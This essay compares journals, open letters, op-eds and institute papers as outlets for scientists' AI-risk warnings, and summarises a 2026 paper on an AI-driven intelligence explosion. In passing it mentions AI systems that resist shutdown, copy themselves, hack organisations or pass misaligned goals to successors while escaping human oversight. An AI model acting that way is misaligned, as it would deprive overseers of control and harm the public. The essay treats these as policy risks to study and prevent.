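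In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill closest to a prohibition. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Its definition refers to abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Somebody would have to observe these abilities, presumably in tests, so the bill would not cover a system that behaved well when tested. Cohen and colleagues' ban would still cover such a system because it is based on training resources. The bill's pause would be broader than their ban, since it would also stop developers of systems that do no long-term planning.

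Their second demand, strict control of those resources, overlaps with American limits on chip exports, which date from October 2022 and are aimed at China's military and AI industry. Those limits have loosened. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In November members of Congress were circulating language that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Even the strictest version would not limit how many chips an American company could buy or stop it from training a long-term planner on them.

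## Journal articles compared with open letters and newspaper op-eds

Scientists can warn governments about AI without publishing in a journal. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2024 article in Science, but they have also signed several open letters and, in September 2026, a long paper that research institutes released. The format affects how far a reader should trust the text and how a critic can respond to it.

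| | Journal opinion article | Open letter | Newspaper op-ed | Institute paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sign | Authors whose article the editor accepts | Anyone the organisers admit | Usually one writer or a few | Anyone the lead authors invite |
| Who checks the text | Editors, often with outside reviewers | The organisers | The newspaper's editors | Colleagues the authors ask |
| Length and references | Up to 3,000 words and 15 references in a Policy Forum | From one sentence to a few pages, few or no references | Around 1,000 words, no reference list | No limit |
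| Time to publication | Usually months | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | As soon as the authors finish |
| Usual demand | Several proposals | One demand | One idea | A long list of options |
| How critics reply | Short letters, or an article elsewhere | A rival statement, or a refusal to sign | A letter or another op-ed | Another paper |

### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. Because the demand was specific, anyone could see that it failed. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that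 year.

The letter also had problems that an editor might have caught. Early versions of the list of signatories included people who had not signed, among them Yann LeCun. One footnote cited a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Soon after the letter came out, four of that paper's authors published a statement opposing the letter. They thought the signatories had focused on imagined future systems and neglected people whom AI companies were already harming.

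The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction is 22 words long and deliberately vague, and it does not say who should act. According to AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, the organisers wrote in a preface that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement could overcome this and "open up discussion". The statement achieved that aim. It provoked Nature's editorial within a month and showed that the heads of three leading AI companies were willing to sign a warning about extinction.

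Those executives were less willing to sign a call for binding rules. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including Hinton, Bengio and ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed but their chief executives did not. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, identifies the demand for binding regulation as the crucial difference from the 2023 letters. That plausibly explains why the chief executives did not sign, but American politics had also turned against international AI rules by then, which would have made signing more awkward.

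The Red Lines signatories did not say what the lines should be. According to Transformer, many of them had signed a statement the year before that named some, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks on their own. This fits the suspicion that a text gets vaguer as its signatories become more numerous and varied. The signatories did set a deadline, but by early December 2026 governments were almost certain to miss it.

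A month after the Red Lines call, the Future of Life Institute published its 30-word Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The more than 800 signatories at launch included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement is clear about the ban but not about when it could be lifted, because it doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how broad it would have to be.

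*Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026, and only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it. By 19 September, it had 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

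The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but some news reports said they had asked for a slowdown. CNN's report, which the Philadelphia television station 6abc carried, had the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*. A short text gives headline writers little detail to work from. Many signatories probably do want a slowdown, but an employee who only wanted governments to have the option could have signed the same sentence.

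The organisers partly made up for this by publishing personal comments from 100 signatories. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the plan would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, a reason the extinction statement's organisers also gave. Readers learn much more from these comments than from a bare signature, and a journal could easily ask 25 authors for similar comments.

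The statement had 1,386 signatories, more than any Policy Forum could have as authors. The number is evidence of opinion inside the companies but doesn't measure it, because nobody knows how many employees saw the statement and chose not to sign. The companies' positions were separate from those of the signatories. 6abc reported that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", while Meta, whose chief scientist had signed, declined to comment.

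On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, made the most detailed demand in any of these letters. They called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would also keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. In the meantime, the signatories wanted developers to keep such models on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. They warned that without immediate changes future incidents would be "far more damaging" (Karadeglija, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*).

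The table applies the test that Ruhl and colleagues used for Policy Forums, which looks for a named actor and a named action.

| Warning | Signatories | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 | AI laboratories, then governments | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds | Nobody named | Make the risk a global priority |
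| Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 200 | Governments | Agree on limits by the end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 800 at launch | Nobody named | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 | The US government | Support work on tools for slowing development |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | About 400 | Developers, then governments | Isolate models that can hack; set up an international body |

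The letters that propose the clearest actions each address a single danger or measure, so a short text can be as specific as a journal article, but it has much less room to show that the measure would work.

### Newspaper op-eds and other solo warnings

Stuart Russell published the op-ed *How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us* in the New York Times in October 2019. He argued that developers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build ones that are uncertain about what people want, which is the idea behind *The Off-Switch Game*. Three weeks later the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in the same newspaper that it was implausible for a machine to be superintelligent and yet lack the common sense to understand what people meant.

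Russell's side can answer that a system could understand its instructions perfectly and still pursue something else. But the exchange was more useful to readers than most replies to opinion articles in Science or Nature. Mitchell had a whole op-ed, rather than the 300 words of a Letter in Science, to make her case to the same readers while they might still remember Russell's.

Newspapers can also carry disputes with very little argument. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told a New York Times podcast that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October. According to The Next Web's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), he said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that rogue AI agents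 talking to each other had once been dismissed as science fiction.

Each had a point that the other didn't answer. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, which was a bad prediction. Huang is also right that no scientific method produces the 10%. But the median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey gave the same figure, so it isn't eccentric. The bus comparison is also little help with policy, because passengers can usually take another bus.

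Authors can be more definite when they write alone. In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In September, he and 21 co-authors wrote only that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". Readers can check Clark's estimate against what happens, and only his name is attached to it.

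### The 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), which Clark co-authored, came out on 28 September 2026 and is about what might happen if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Seven of its 22 authors had also signed the May 2024 article in Science: Hinton, Bengio, Dawn Song, Philip Torr, Sheila McIlraith, Jeff Clune and Sören Mindermann. Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had not. None of the authors listed an institution in China, whereas four did in 2024, though the authors thank a colleague for a Chinese translation.

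They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

The article starts with how much of this work AI already does. By Anthropic's own measurement, the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The article also mentions weaknesses, including that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

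If AI reached the level of an expert researcher, a company could run very many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would stop serving customers and use all its capacity for research. Even a hundredth of the central figure, 200,000, would be far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

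A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because new ideas get harder to find. The authors describe the contest between the two with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, so that their ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

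Historical estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

The result depends heavily on r, and there is little evidence for its value. The 90% ranges for the three estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which no explosion happens. If λ were 0.81 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be about 0.8. The same nine doublings would then take a little over six years, and progress at the end would be less than a third as fast as at the start.

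Chan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the estimates. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make r look too high. The studies measure labour crudely, by counting the people who published papers in a field. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make r look too low.

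Even a high r might not be enough for software alone to cause an explosion. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the available data suggest that it could not, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Training runs can take three months or more, so a year's progress every five weeks would have to come mostly from improving existing models or from much shorter runs, and it is unclear how far either can go.

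Many experienced people would regard the whole picture as premature. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the current use of AI in research as the beginning of a self-improvement loop, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. If the spreadsheet view is right, AI will write most of the code but progress will continue at roughly its present rate. Outsiders could check this with the right data.

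### Its dangers and policy priorities

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years, but they see three dangers. First, society would have less time to adapt. In their best example, a biological threat, AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but viruses spread by themselves, while vaccines have to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. Second, humans could lose oversight of research they no longer do, which would let a system with the wrong goals pass them on to its successors. Third, a state or company could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and fear of that might lead a rival to attack first.

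They give policymakers three priorities:

- **Finding out what is happening inside companies.** Governments should consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve and how they divide spending between people and computing power. These figures would also give better estimates of r. The authors say existing laws either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify what to report. Outside auditors could work inside a company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
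- **Steering and constraining an explosion.** Options include safety conditions for continued development, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, plans for pausing particular work in data centres, and tools to check whether countries are keeping an agreement.
- **Preparing society to adapt.** Governments should write emergency plans, fund medical defences and make sure that legislatures, courts and citizens can detect unlawful uses of AI.

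The first priority is the easiest to defend, because it is useful whether or not an explosion is coming. Without it, officials would probably learn from the resulting products that an explosion had started. The second carries a danger, acknowledged in the article, that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except its favourite.

The paper presents most of its proposals as things that policymakers "should consider", so it would do only moderately well on Ruhl and colleagues' test despite its length. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research institute where Alan Chan works, is firmer and includes "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the urgent priorities. Neither text suggests what the limit should be or which agency would enforce it.

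### What a journal might have added

According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, Chan and colleagues' paper comes from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, where two of them work. GovAI's page links to the programme's copy. Chan and colleagues do not name a journal or explain why they published this way. A journal version may still follow, as the calculations are in "Supplementary Materials", the term *Science* uses. Mindermann, who shares an asterisk with Chan in the author list, probably helped to coordinate the 2024 article and so would have known how long journal publication could take.

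Speed was probably a good reason not to wait for a journal. Under the paper's tentative extrapolation, months-long research projects could be automated by mid-2028, about 21 months after the paper came out. A seven-month delay, like the one between the 2024 article's preprint and its publication, would have used up a third of that time. The figure for Anthropic's automated research had risen from 1% to 26% in five months, so it would have been out of date by the time a journal printed it.

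Chan and colleagues cite 92 sources, and their main text is longer than a Policy Forum may be. The extra space was a smaller advantage than it looks, because the 2024 article had 95 sources, counting its supplementary references. A determined group can therefore get plenty of evidence into Science, though few print readers will see it.

The authors did not need a journal to get attention. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, covered the paper for Axios on the day it came out, as did The Next Web and the Wall Street Journal. Reporters presumably cared more that Hinton and the chief scientist of OpenAI were among the authors than about who had published the paper. Unknown researchers making the same argument would have benefited much more from being accepted by Science.

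Checking by outside reviewers is a stronger reason to publish in a journal. The authors thank Anson Ho, Tom Cunningham and Cheryl Wu for feedback, and all three co-wrote studies that the paper relies on. They were well placed to notice a mistake in how the authors used their results, but less likely to object that the results were weak. An outside reviewer might have insisted on putting the 90% ranges for r beside the central estimates instead of in a note after the references. As it was, Olson reported the scenario of a year's advances in a matter of weeks, though he added that the authors considered an explosion far from certain.

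The paper is also weak on disclosure. It lists Song only under Berkeley, while *Pacing the Frontier* lists her as a vice-president for AI research at Meta, a company that the proposed reporting rules would probably cover. There is no reason to think she was hiding the job, since she signed the earlier statement publicly. But although Science requires every author to declare competing interests, the paper has no section on them, and a reader who saw only the paper would not learn of the job.

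### When a journal is worth the wait

A journal is the better choice when a proposal will still be relevant in a year and depends on technical claims that officials can't judge. For example, Congress would need years to set up the Pathogen Data Board proposed in the February 2026 article on biological data, so a few months of review made little difference, and infectious-disease researchers were more likely to take the proposal seriously after biologists had examined it. A journal's name also helps researchers more when they have no famous co-authors.

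A journal article is a poor choice for reacting to an incident. After agents broke into several organisations, the signatories of the October 2026 letter wanted developers to isolate their models at once. Their advice was simple and did not need 15 references. A Policy Forum on containment might have been more careful, but it could have come out after another round of tests.

Supporters of journals can object that every group with a warning thinks its own is urgent. Haste also made the pause letter easier to dismiss, because opponents could point to the false signatures and the dispute over its footnote. Supporters of faster formats can reply that readers of a Policy Forum usually can't tell whether anyone outside the journal reviewed it.

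Authors can often avoid choosing between speed and peer review by posting a paper before submitting it to Science, as Bengio and colleagues did. Officials can then read the draft while reviewers take their time. But most people read the unreviewed version, because reporters rarely cover the same argument twice. If a reviewer finds a serious mistake seven months later, the authors would need to tell the officials and journalists who relied on the draft, and no journal requires this.
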